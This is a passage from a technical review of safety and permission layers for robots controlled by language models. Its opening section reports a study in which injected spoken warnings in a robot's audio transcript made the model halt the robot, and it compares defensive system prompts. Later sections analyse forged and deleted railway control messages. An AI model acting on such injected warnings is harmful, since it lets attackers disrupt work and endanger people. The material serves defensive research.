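An attacker may want the robot to stop. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) added short safety warnings to the transcript of what a simulated home robot had heard. Averaged over four models and all the defences, the most effective order to stop halted the robot in 33.9% of trials. A warning about an overheating motor, which a camera can't check, stopped it in 10.9%, while warnings about hazards such as a spill or a child nearby stopped it in 4.1% or less. A series of different warnings worked better than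 the same one repeated.

Steinberg and Gal tested seven system prompts, including a baseline that told the model to trust the audio and others that told it to distrust or verify it. The prompts that reduced false stops also reduced the response to real hazards. Some replaced stops with false alerts or repeated acknowledgements, so the robot still didn't do its job. The tests covered only the models' decisions, with no physical robot, but the trade-off is likely to remain wherever a spoken warning is the model's only evidence of a hazard. In a cell with separate safety-rated sensors for detecting people, the model can treat speech more sceptically, because the arm will still stop for a person if the model ignores a shout.

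Neither a credential nor a speed limit prevents these false stops, since both layers normally allow the robot to stand still. An attacker can also stop an arm by triggering its internal supervision. Quarta and colleagues explain that a controller that monitors speed and position can detect tampering with its calibration during a movement and stop safely. Repeated tampering would keep the arm out of service even though the safety response worked each time. They quote a FANUC executive's estimate that unplanned downtime can cost up to $20,000 in potential profit per minute.

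Stopping a robot can itself be dangerous. *Security Landscape for Robotics* warns that a mechanism that can halt an entire system would be prone to problems in a compromised robot. A UR10e that loads an oven could stop with its gripper inside, and after each needless stop in the assembly cell, a person may come within the arm's reach to restart it.

The designers of the F-16's automatic collision-avoidance system ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. The system doesn't start a recovery during a landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety buffers for low flying or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust, although it also lets a person remove the protection.

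### Faults by layer

The table covers the UR10e's assembly cell, where no sensors track people. It assumes that the credential lists objects, zones and a speed of 0.25 m/s, and that the gateway checks declared values. It also assumes that the controller has its own correct speed limit and fixed safety planes, unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Fault | Credential | Controller | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
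| Safe movement of the wrong object | Detects | Misses | Detects |
| Signed speed limit too high | Misses | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Same wrong speed limit in both records | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Zone in the wrong frame or from an old map, in both records | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Declared speed lower than the real speed | Misses | Detects above 0.25 m/s | Detects above 0.25 m/s |
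| Heavier load than planned | Misses | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Permitted actions that are dangerous in sequence | Misses without a state condition | Misses | Misses without a state condition |
| Command sent around the gateway, safety functions intact | Misses | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Loosened safety settings, commands still pass the gateway | Limits the damage | Misses | Limits the damage |
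| Command sent around the gateway and loosened safety settings | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| False position estimate shared by both | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| False warning that stops the arm | Misses | Misses | Misses |

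## How strong is the evidence for each layer?

The table of faults assumes that each layer works as intended. Someone who relies on the 0.25 m/s limit in the assembly cell needs evidence that the issuer signed that number, that the arm can stop in time from that speed, that the safety system will react if the arm goes faster, and that the real arm behaves like the one in the calculations.

### Proofs, assessments and tests

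| Evidence | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | Forging or altering the credential is infeasible | The key is secret, and certain mathematical problems are hard to solve |
| Proof about a model of the motion | The modelled arm stays within its limit | The real arm, sensors and brakes stay within the model's error bounds |
| Functional-safety assessment | The safety function rarely fails when someone needs it | The failure data for its parts are right, and the integrator configured it correctly |
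| Tests | What happened in the tested cases | Later cases resemble the tested ones |

Strong evidence for one layer doesn't make up for weak evidence for another. A single guess at a 128-bit authentication code has about a 3 × 10⁻³⁹ chance of being right. Doubling the code's length would make a correct guess far less likely, but it wouldn't make the arm's safety system less likely to fail. And if the integrator wrongly set the speed limit to 0.5 m/s, even a perfectly reliable safety system would enforce that limit.

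Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether the engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. Proofs and failure-rate calculations mostly belong to verification. They can't show that 0.25 m/s was the right limit for this arm, gripper and worker. Showing that requires a risk assessment and measurements in the cell.

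Tests can also supply numbers that a proof does not determine, such as how far ahead the wheeled robot's monitor has to predict. Zheng and colleagues accept setting thresholds this way, but warn that a measured threshold is not a formal guarantee.

### What performance level d means

ISO 13849 is the standard for the safety-related parts of a machine's control system. It grades each safety function by its performance level, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous-failure rates, which Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* lists from the 2006 edition:

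| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

A dangerous failure is one that would keep the function from acting when someone needed it. It can hurt someone only if the arm also exceeds its limit, with a person in the way, before anyone notices the failure. A risk assessment determines the level a function needs, and the designers must then show that their design reaches it. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, explains both steps in its guide to the standard.

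Designers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts and how they are connected. Suppose a safety function has two channels that can each stop the arm. Each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, and a test every 1,000 hours finds any failure. The chance that a given channel fails between two tests is 1 in 100, so the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for example through a shared power supply, they add another 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within level d, and most of it comes from the failures that disable both channels at once.

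ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) gives more exact formulas based on Markov models, which track the probability that a system is in each possible state of repair. According to the report's draft, the models assume constant failure rates, and users have to check that this assumption holds for their system. It does not hold for a brake that becomes more likely to fail as it wears.

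Engineers can calculate a performance level for relays and circuit boards because these parts have known rates of random failure. A VLA's weights can cause it to command a dangerous movement even when the hardware works perfectly, so there is no component failure rate to use in the calculation.

### What current arms claim

Universal Robots' current manual, *Safety Functions Table*, lists the company's safety functions at level d, Category 3, with a dangerous-failure rate below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each function. Category 3 means that a single fault must not disable the function. At a rate just under that limit, a fleet of 10,000 arms that each run 4,000 hours a year would have about seven dangerous failures of any one function annually.

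Standard Bots claims performance level e, Category 4, for the Core arm's safety circuitry, including its emergency stop and its digital inputs and outputs. An external emergency-stop button connects to a pair of inputs, and if one wire breaks, the two inputs no longer match and the control box reports a fault. The company leaves the integrator to calculate the performance level of the finished system.

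That calculation can give a lower level than any of the parts has alone. Universal Robots tells integrators to add the failure rates of everything a combined function depends on. If a laser scanner with a rate of 9 × 10⁻⁷ triggers the arm's stop, the total is 1.08 × 10⁻⁶, which is in the range for level c even though both parts are in the range for level d. A credential gateway in the chain would add its own failure rate, and Helixar Labs publishes no figure for it. The simplest way to keep the arm's rating is to leave the gateway out of the safety function, as Helixar Labs already does with emergency stops.

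The rating also covers less of the robot's behaviour than an integrator might expect. Universal Robots does not monitor the gripper, so level d provides no assurance that the gripper will keep hold of a part. When the arm exceeds its force limit, the rated function stops it. The standard controller then makes the small backward movement that would release a clamped hand, but Universal Robots excludes that movement from the safety function. The limits also have tolerances of 50 mm/s for tool speed and 25 N for force. These are a fifth of the sample credential's speed limit and half of its force limit, which is large enough to matter when an integrator enters the limits.

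### Why testing alone can't show these rates

If a function fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the tests have to run without failure until that chance falls to 5%:

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

Confirming a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper edge of level d, would take about 3 million hours of operation. One arm running day and night would need 342 years, and 1,000 arms would need about four months. Someone would also have to trigger the function regularly, because a failed speed monitor looks the same as a working one until the arm goes too fast. Confirming the rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour that Universal Robots states would take nearly 17 million hours.

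Commercial aviation sets a harder target. Hobbs and colleagues put the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which would take 3 billion failure-free flight hours to demonstrate. Engineers therefore rely on calculation and controlled development for such rates, and use tests to look for mistakes in both.

### Reading the reported tests

The trials of credentials and filters are far smaller. When a test has n independent, randomly chosen cases and no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with it at 95% confidence is

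1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n for large n. The next table applies this formula to tests without failures, and gives a 95% range, calculated by Wilson's method, for the others.

| Test | What ran | Failures | Failure rate, if cases were random and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excavator gateway | Decisions on commands | 0 of 552 attacks | Below 0.54% |
| AuthGuard-R | Decisions on described actions | 0 of 109 unauthorised proposals | Below 2.7% |
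| Simplex on a wheeled robot | Simulation with the monitor's own model | 0 of 4,000 runs | Below 0.08% |
| Multi-link filter, 300 mm one-way hazard | Simulation | 140 of 624 episodes | 19% to 26% |
| SARA shield, clamping | Physical arm and a measuring device | 0 of 100 impacts | Below 3.0% |
| ContactRL, force above 50 N | Physical arm and people | 0 of 360 handovers | Below 0.8% |
| Multi-link filter | Physical arm | 3 of 16 episodes | 7% to 43% |
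| Simplex with a neural network | Physical wheeled robot | 0 of 3 runs | Below 63% |

The simulated wheeled robot has the smallest bound in the table, but the physical one strayed more than 5 m from its path with the same one-period prediction. More simulated runs would have lowered the bound without revealing the wheel slip that the model left out. The interface tests of the excavator gateway and AuthGuard-R involve no motion, so they can show that software refuses a command but not that the machine then stays still, which requires a physical trial.

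Repeated trials are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. ContactRL's 360 handovers involved only 12 people. If the main risk is that an occasional person moves in an unusual way, the useful sample is closer to 12, which gives an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate. AuthGuard-R's 109 proposals came from five categories of attack, and a sample of five with no failures gives a bound of 45%. SARA shield's clamping tests repeated each combination of tool and body part five times, which measured repeatability well, but they covered only 20 combinations.

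Even a correctly calculated percentage can mislead when applied to attacks, because an attacker does not pick commands at random. A gateway that wrongly accepts one command in a million would protect well against a planner's random mistakes. But an attacker who found a command it wrongly accepts could send it repeatedly, and a gateway with fixed rules would accept it every time.

Designed attacks are better evidence about individual checks. The excavator tests show that the recheck at dispatch blocks the kinds of attack in the suite. They don't measure how likely a new attack is to succeed. An outside team would be more likely to think of attacks that the gateway's designers overlooked.

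With the multi-link filter, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes, compared with 11 of 16 without it. If the episodes were independent and the filter had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The trial is therefore fair evidence that the filter helps, but it is too small to give a precise contact rate with the filter, which could plausibly be anywhere from one episode in 14 to nearly half.

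### What a change does to the evidence

New policy weights don't change the arm's performance level, because that level doesn't depend on the policy. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that engineers need not verify a whole system again if they can show that an updated component meets the same requirements at its interfaces. But a new policy may command dangerous movements more often, which raises the chance that one will coincide with a failed safety function. The new policy also needs its own tests and, under HDP-P, a credential with the new hash.

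The filter loses this independence when it uses the policy's internals. KNOWS relies on the VLA's attention, so engineers who change the VLA's weights also have to retest the filter.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Performance level, and motion proofs that treat the policy as a black box | Task and collision tests, policy hash, any filter that uses the policy's internals |
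| Lower speed limit in the credential | Contact measurements made at the higher speed | Signature, any safe region computed for the old limit |
| Higher speed limit in the credential | Proof that signatures are hard to forge | Signature, risk assessment, stopping distance, contact measurements |
| Settings of the safety controller | Failure rate of its hardware | Validation of the new settings in the cell |
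| Hardware or software of the safety controller | Signatures on existing credentials | Performance level, response times, motion proofs that depend on them |

Raising the credential's limit from 0.25 to 0.4 m/s raises the force on a free hand from 52 to 83 N, by the two-mass formula, and the old measurements don't cover the new speed. An issuer could avoid repeating the assessment for every job if the integrator validated the cell up to a maximum speed and the controller refused any credential with a higher limit.

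Universal Robots likewise requires integrators to verify and validate the settings for each application. It waives regular checks of stopping performance if the arm's stopping-time and stopping-distance functions are active, because these functions monitor the arm's stopping ability while it moves.

### Learned policies behind a trusted layer

The most explicit standard for this arrangement comes from aviation. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes how a drone can use a function that doesn't meet the usual aerospace standards, such as a machine-learning autopilot. It is still in ASTM's 2026 volume of standards. The design resembles Simplex, with a monitor, a switch and a recovery function, but adds an input manager that checks sensor data before the other trusted parts use it.

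The four trusted parts must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets, while the learned function need not. ASTM also requires designers to work out where the protection applies. If D_M is the set of conditions in which the monitor can reliably detect misbehaviour, and D_R the set in which a recovery function can reliably respond, the protected region is their overlap:

D = D_M ∩ D_R.

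Suppose a robot's monitor can detect people only in front of the arm, and its designers have shown that the brakes work with loads up to 5 kg. The protection then covers only loads up to 5 kg in front of the arm. The standard forbids designers from using the system outside those limits, such as with a 10 kg load in front of the arm or any load behind it.

Designers must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. F3269 allows them to upgrade the learned function with few changes to the aircraft's certification, but tells them not to use the trusted layer as a substitute for designing that function well. Hobbs and colleagues agree. None of the four trusted parts checks who authorised a command, so compliance with F3269 would not be evidence for a credential.

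For industrial equipment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls. It is a technical report, which offers guidance rather than requirements. A technical specification with the same title, TS 22440, is in preparation. According to ISO/IEC, guidance on using conventional safety functions this way is proposed for Part 2, and the comment period on Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. These documents support certifying the layer around a learned policy, but they don't provide a way to convert the policy's test results into a performance level.

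Cutting the motor power leaves a UR10e in a safe state, but a humanoid may fall over, so one of the assumptions behind that layer does not hold for humanoids. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (committee draft 25785-1) covers robots that need active control to stay balanced. The fallback for such a robot has to keep the motors running and the robot upright, so an assessor needs evidence about a balancing controller as well as about a switch that cuts the power.

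ISO noted in its original proposal for the standard that companies were already using self-balancing robots, but that ISO 10218 did not address the risks of a robot that moves around. Prather argued in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for ASTM, that humanoids exceed the scope of existing standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

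*How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the ISO working group, says that development began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years, which implies publication around mid-2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, and it leaves the rules for integrating a robot into a particular application to a separate Part 2.

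## How do deployed systems combine signed limits with onboard enforcement?

Most of the signed credentials described so far are drafts or prototypes, but railways already run trains on permissions sent by radio. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), a computer on the train enforces those permissions with the brakes. ETCS is part of a wider traffic-management standard called ERTMS. By the end of 2014, about 80,000 km of track had ERTMS equipment, more than half of it in Asia.

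### From a movement authority to the brakes

On many ETCS lines, a trackside computer called a radio block centre manages the trains in its area. Each train reports its position, calculated from transponders on the track and the distance it has travelled since the last one. If the track ahead is clear, the centre sends the train a movement authority. Digirata's *Digiradan sanasto* (2026), the glossary of Finland's digital rail programme, defines this as permission to move to a specific location, with supervision of speed. The centre adds an authentication code computed with a key it shares with the train, so the authority counts as a signed credential in the sense used here, although it has no digital signature.

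The movement authority sets where the train must stop, and the onboard computer calculates when to brake. It bases this on the train's own brakes, the slope and the measured speed, and repeats the calculation several times a second. The calculation allows for the train going faster than its sensors report and continuing to accelerate until the brakes take hold.

The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) gives figures for a three-coach passenger train travelling at 160 km/h on a slight downhill slope. Suppose the train receives an authority that ends 5 km ahead:

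| Distance left | What happens at 160 km/h |
|---|---|
| 5,000 m | The train receives the authority |
| 2,107 m | The display tells the driver to prepare to brake |
| 1,707 m | The permitted speed begins to fall |
| 1,529 m | The computer applies the emergency brake if the driver has not slowed down |

If the centre extends the authority during the first 2.9 km, the driver never has to slow down.

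The braking inequality alone would allow a later intervention. The train covers 156 m during the 3.5 s the brakes take to build up, then another 760 m stopping at a nominal 1.3 m/s², for a total of 916 m. The other 613 m or so allows for errors in the measured speed, the slope, wet rails and brakes that perform worse than usual. Even on dry rails, the computer's calculation uses less than three quarters of this train's nominal deceleration.

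Because each train does its own calculation, the centre can send the same authority to trains with very different brakes. A freight train with slow-acting brakes, travelling at only 100 km/h, gets its first indication 2,189 m before the stop, which is farther from the stop than for the passenger train at 160 km/h. The track's owner is responsible for the signalling and slope data, and the train's operator for the brake data. In a robot cell, the issuer could similarly supply a zone, and the integrator could supply data on the arm's stopping performance.

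Several speed limits can apply on one stretch of track, such as a temporary restriction and a restriction at a level crossing. ETCS combines them by taking the lowest limit at each point. *A Subset of Requirements for Benchmarking of Tools* (Mentre, Pinte and Pottier, 2012) calls the result the most restrictive speed profile. If the limit is 160 km/h for the line, 140 km/h for the train and 80 km/h for a temporary restriction, the computer enforces 80 km/h within the restriction and 140 km/h elsewhere.

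ETCS can also supervise separate driving software that does not need to be trusted with safety. In automatic driving mode, this software controls the traction and brakes while ETCS keeps its full protection against excessive speed and overrunning the movement authority, according to the *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) from the EU's railway agency (ERA), UNISIG and the EEIG ERTMS Users Group. ERA's *ETCS control elements (CNT)* specifies that the driving software does not command the emergency brake. A learned policy behind a Simplex monitor has much the same role as this software.

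Isolation mode deliberately bypasses the protection by disconnecting the ETCS equipment from the brakes, and the driver sees an indication of this. Mentre and colleagues propose using software tools to prove that the equipment never enters this mode unless the driver requests it. A robot cell would need an equally visible indication that someone had bypassed its controller.

### What an attacker could do to the messages

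De Ruiter, Thomas and Chothia (2016), in *A Formal Security Analysis of ERTMS Train to Trackside Protocols*, modelled EuroRadio, the protocol that authenticates messages between the train and the radio block centre. They used ProVerif, which automatically searches for attacks on a protocol. They assumed that the cryptography was unbreakable and that the attacker controlled the communication channel.

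| Attacker's aim | Normal messages | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the secret keys | Impossible in the model | Impossible in the model |
| Insert a false message | Impossible | Possible |
| Replay or reorder messages | Impossible | Possible |
| Delete a message unnoticed | Possible | Possible |

The results for normal messages come from a model with three application messages, so they don't prove the same for longer journeys. The analysis also found that the specification did not define what a train should do if a radio block centre other than the expected one answered.

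Emergency stop messages carry no authentication code, which lets them through quickly but also lets an attacker forge them. A well-timed false stop could disrupt a whole line. De Ruiter and colleagues recommend adding a code and still giving the messages priority. Cancelling an emergency stop already requires an authenticated message, so under the existing rules someone without a key may be able to restrict a train's movement but can't lift the restriction.

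Deletion is more dangerous because it can block a genuine stop message. The train then continues under its old authority, and at 160 km/h it would cover the 5 km in the example in about two minutes. ETCS has a timer for lost contact. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* describes it as the maximum time without a safe message before the train reacts. Each country sets the time and the reaction, which can be normal braking, emergency braking or nothing. De Ruiter and colleagues found that the defaults were no time limit and no reaction.

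Under that default, a train that loses its radio still brakes for the end of its authority, so it doesn't run on indefinitely. But if a hazard appears before that point, only a new message can shorten the authority.

### How likely was a forged authority?

The 2016 analysis left the strength of the authentication code for later work. Chothia, Ordean and colleagues (2017) found in *An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS Train to Trackside Communication* that weaknesses in the code and the message format could let an attacker forge a movement authority that a train would accept. The attacker would first have to observe two different messages with the same code under the same key.

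EuroRadio's code has 64 bits, so there are N = 2⁶⁴ possible values. If an attacker watches S sessions with M messages each, the chance of at least one such coincidence is about

1 − e^(−M²S/(2N)).

Chothia and colleagues assumed a country the size of the UK, with 4,000 trains a day, ten-hour sessions, and 32-byte messages sent at a steady 10 kilobits per second. That gives about 1.4 million messages per session. An attacker who monitored the traffic of every control centre would have a 1% chance of succeeding after 45 days and about a 50% chance after eight years.

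Real ETCS sessions were shorter and carried less data, and Chothia and colleagues concluded there was no immediate danger. A single train would have to send about 610 million messages under one session key to reach a 1% chance, which would take about 180 days at 10 kilobits per second. Chothia and colleagues give 23 days, which fits 10 kilobytes per second instead. Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board and Network Rail agreed that EuroRadio was unsafe over a faster radio link. They also thought monitoring the whole network would be harder than breaking into a key management centre or bribing staff.

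As a short-term remedy, Chothia and colleagues proposed that the radio block centre force a new session key after 4,496 messages. This would limit an attacker who watches 5,000 sessions a day for a year to a one-in-a-million chance of success. At the data rate they assumed, however, the train would need a new key about every two minutes.

Onboard enforcement protects a train from a driver who exceeds the authority, but it would give limited protection against a forged authority. The computer would still hold the train to the limits it had and brake in time for the end of the authority, but that end would be in the wrong place. A robot with its own installed zones could compare a forged credential with them.

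### What has replaced the scheme

The replacement covers only newer radio links. UNISIG's *ERTMS End-to-End Security* (2023), a specification from the companies that build signalling equipment, adds Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web connections. The train and the trackside computer authenticate each other with certificates and check that each message has not been altered. Encryption is optional because reading a train's permission to move is less dangerous than changing it.

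According to EU-Rail's *Migration Guideline* (2026), train control uses TLS 1.3 only over 5G radio. The older GSM radio has no TLS layer, and UNISIG keeps the EuroRadio protocol for ETCS over GPRS, GSM's packet-data service. The weakness that Chothia and colleagues found therefore disappears from each railway line when that line switches to 5G.

UNISIG separates the security layer from the safety layer above it, so engineers can update the cryptography without reapproving the safety rating. The same separation would suit a robot cell, where a flaw in a signature library may need fixing within days, while a change to the safety controller requires new validation.

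TLS protects the connection, but the UNISIG specification doesn't cover risks at the endpoints. An attacker who took over a radio block centre could send a false movement authority over a secure channel. Revoking a certificate is also much slower than withdrawing a movement authority. The computers check certificates when they open a connection, and servers that supply stored certificate status reports refresh them every ten hours by default. A signaller who needs to stop a train therefore has to send it a message rather than revoke a certificate.

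### Permission before take-off

Under rules that India's Directorate General of Civil Aviation issued in 2018, pilots of most drones had to request permission for a flight through an online platform called Digital Sky. The approval was a digitally signed file that named the aircraft, the permitted area, and the start and end times. Under this scheme, called "No Permission, No Takeoff", a module on the drone checked the file and kept the motors from starting without a valid one.

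The module also kept a signed flight log that recorded any breach of the permitted area or time. The regulator can use the log as evidence, but the log doesn't control the drone. To control drones in flight, the 2018 rules required most of them to have geofencing, which keeps an aircraft inside a set boundary, and either a return-home function or an automatic system for ending the flight. Both responses can be unsafe, because the straight route home may cross a forbidden area and a drone that ends its flight over a road may hit someone.

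A compliance test for such a module has to cover both its checks on signed files and its enforcement of limits in flight. Testers can present an expired file, one for another aircraft and one with an altered boundary, and check on the ground that the motors stay off. They also have to fly the drone towards the boundary and past the end time, because a module could pass every ground test and still let the drone drift over the boundary in a strong wind. They have to compare the drone's real track with its signed log as well, because the module could sign a false position if its satellite receiver were wrong.

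The Drone Rules 2021 list "No Permission, No Takeoff" hardware and software among the safety features that the government may require in the future by notice, giving owners at least six months to comply. India's experience is therefore better evidence that a regulator can specify signed permissions for moving machines than that these permissions reduce accidents.

Trusted Flight, an open-source design associated with the drone-management software Aerobridge, uses a permission token for a similar purpose. The token is a JSON Web Token, a compact signed record that many websites use for logins. A drone that already has the issuer's public key can check the token offline. The format has standard fields for the issuer and expiry time, but none for a boundary or maximum height. Whoever adapts it for flight has to define those fields, and the flight controller has to enforce the limits they contain.

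### Installed settings and their checksum

On an industrial arm, an authorised person enters the limits on site and the safety controller enforces them. The UR10e's checksum of these settings has four characters, such as BF4B, so it has 65,536 possible values. If the values are evenly spread, an accidental change has a one in 65,536 chance of leaving the checksum the same, which is good enough for catching mistakes. The checksum is a weak defence against deliberate edits, because someone could adjust an unimportant setting until the old checksum reappeared. A longer checksum would make this harder, but anyone who knew the method could still compute the correct checksum for the altered settings, whereas a new signature would require the private key.

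To combine signed limits with onboard enforcement, the integrator could compute a cryptographic hash of all the safety settings, and the issuer could include it in the credential, as HDP-P does with a hash of the learned policy. The gateway would then refuse to start a job if someone had changed the settings since the issuer approved them. This requires a trustworthy way to read the settings from the arm, because an attacker who controlled the arm's software might report the old settings.

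When several speed limits are active, some arms already apply the lowest, as the train does. If an arm has a general limit of 0.5 m/s and a limit of 0.25 m/s for manual mode, it can't move faster than 0.25 m/s while someone is guiding it by hand. Nobody has to decide which setting has priority, and adding another limit can never allow the arm to move faster.

### A combination rule for the UR10e

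These systems suggest a rule for the assembly cell. The credential may tighten the installed limit but never loosen it, the controller checks the measured speed, and expiry triggers a stop that the integrator has defined in advance. For speed, the limit in force is

v_max = min(v_installed, v_credential, v_state),

where v_state is any limit that depends on the current situation, such as the distance to a person. For excluded zones, the arm has to stay out of every zone on either list. For a minimum distance, the larger value applies.

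| Situation | Installed limit | Signed limit | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job beside a person | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s | Works at up to 0.25 m/s |
| Issuer types 2.5 instead of 0.25 | 0.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s | Works at up to 0.5 m/s |
| Integrator lowers the installed limit | 0.2 m/s | 0.25 m/s | Works at up to 0.2 m/s |
| Credential is missing or invalid | 0.5 m/s | None | Does not start |
| Credential expires during a movement | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s until expiry | Makes its planned exit at up to 0.25 m/s, then stands still |

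The rule also covers a tool that moves at 0.4 m/s after its command declared 0.2 m/s. A controller enforcing the signed limit would slow or stop the arm.

The typing error shows the rule's weakness. The installed limit reduces the error's effect, but the arm still moves at twice the speed the issuer intended. The gateway could refuse any credential whose limit is above the installed one, since such a value suggests a mistake. But this check would miss the error if the issuer typed 0.4 instead of 0.25, because 0.4 is below the installed limit.

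A gateway can't apply the rule on a UR10e by rewriting the arm's safety settings for every job, because the arm loses power when someone unlocks them. But the arm can switch to a stricter set of limits when it receives a signal from outside equipment, so the integrator could install 0.5 m/s as the normal limit and 0.25 m/s as the stricter one. The gateway would select the stricter set for any credential between 0.25 and 0.5 m/s. The wiring should make a lost signal select the stricter set too.

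This arrangement has only two speed settings. If the issuer signs a limit of 0.3 m/s, the arm has to work at 0.25 m/s. If the issuer signs 0.1 m/s, the safety system has no setting low enough, so the options are to refuse the job or let the ordinary controller hold the lower speed without a safety rating. Because tool speed has a tolerance of 50 mm/s, an integrator who needs the tool to stay below 0.25 m/s should set the stricter limit to 0.20 m/s.

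Tightening a limit during a movement also takes time. An arm that brakes at 0.83 m/s² needs 0.3 s to slow from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s and travels about 110 mm in that time. If a new zone begins closer than the stopping distance, the arm can't stop before entering it. It is safer to apply a stricter credential before the movement starts, and to use an ordinary stop for anything urgent.

### Does the rule keep safety outside the permission check?

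*Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* (Morrison, 2026) proposes signed permissions for software agents that control industrial equipment, such as turbines and circuit breakers. Each command carries an envelope that identifies the agent and the person it acts for. The envelope also contains that person's consent to this action on this equipment, a human approval where the risk requires one, and a record for later audit. A gateway refuses the command if any required part is missing, expired, revoked or impossible to check.

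The draft forbids any safety function from depending on this envelope. An emergency shutdown has to work even when every network and permission server is down. Morrison reasons that a permission check determines who may start a process and has no role in how the process protects itself.

Most of the combination rule passes this test. If the gateway crashes, the installed limit stays in force because the safety controller does not need the credential to apply it. If the revocation server is unreachable, the arm rejects new jobs but can still stop for a person or release a trapped hand.

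The rule fails if the worker's safety depends on the signed number. Suppose a risk assessment shows that the arm must stay below 0.25 m/s whenever someone is in the cell, but the installed limit is 0.5 m/s and only the credential contains the lower figure. A failed gateway or a wrong credential would then remove a protection the worker needs. The integrator has to set the installed limit to 0.25 m/s or have a safety-rated sensor trigger that limit when someone enters. The credential can then lower the speed further for other reasons, such as a fragile part or an untested policy.

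Morrison's risk classes support the same division. A change within a preapproved safe range requires consent, but a human decision when the change is made is only recommended. A change outside that range requires a record that a named person approved it. Moving at 0.2 m/s under an installed limit of 0.5 m/s falls in the lower risk class, and raising the limit falls in the higher one.

Under ETCS, a train's safety depends on an authenticated message, which seems to contradict Morrison. But railway engineers treat the movement authority as part of the safety function and build the whole chain to that standard. The rate at which the onboard equipment fails to command the brakes when it should must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour, about a hundred times stricter than the lowest rate in performance level d. A robot gateway built from ordinary software, with a language model upstream, falls far short of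 that standard. Until somebody builds and assesses a gateway to such a standard, Morrison's separation is the better choice for robots.

The draft requires a revocation to stop future actions within a declared time, but doesn't specify how to end a movement in progress, so the integrator has to define that stop. It also leaves the encoding and the connection to particular control protocols for later. Morrison reports no interoperable implementations, so the comparison tests the rule's design, not its performance.

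### The cost in complexity and refused work

European railways took more than ten years to agree on how to calculate a safe stop. Before they agreed, different suppliers' computers gave different braking distances for the same type of train, and a train that crossed borders might need several national braking curves.

Cautious limits also reduce capacity, because a longer braking distance means a longer gap between trains. When the three-coach train's braking curve is based on a general percentage instead of the train's own measured data, the first indication comes 2,464 m before the stop instead of 2,107 m, a difference of 357 m with the same brakes. AŽD's *ETCS Braking curves*, an analysis by a Czech signalling company and a railway research institute, argues that the system should be less restrictive when a train is already braking hard enough to reach its target speed in time.

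The robot cell has a similar trade-off. A one-metre movement takes at least 4 s at 0.25 m/s, compared with 2 s at 0.5 m/s. Credential expiry adds a smaller delay. If a credential lasts five minutes and a cycle takes 10 s, a gateway that refuses to start a cycle it can't finish wastes up to 10 s per credential, or about 3% of the credential's lifetime. Renewing the credential early avoids this if the network is working.

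Upgrading the security of a system in use is expensive too. EU-Rail expects key management centres to support both TLS 1.2 and 1.3, along with two kinds of certificate cryptography, and railways have to upgrade an existing centre before adding new trains or radio block centres that depend on it. The EU regulation that introduced the latest generation of ETCS includes two system versions, only one of which is fully compatible with older equipment. A factory with robot arms of different ages and makes would face the same problem on a smaller scale. An old arm that couldn't check a new credential would have to stand idle or work without one.

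A gateway that refuses every command it can't check also gives an attacker a way to stop work. Morrison acknowledges that someone who makes valid permissions impossible to verify can deny an operator control of the plant. Storing the issuer's public key and recent revocation data locally helps, but the gateway may then accept a credential that the issuer has just withdrawn. Morrison requires each site to declare how old the revocation data may become. For the assembly cell, a one-hour limit would keep the arm working through a short network failure, but a credential revoked at the start of the failure could still be used to start new jobs for most of that hour.
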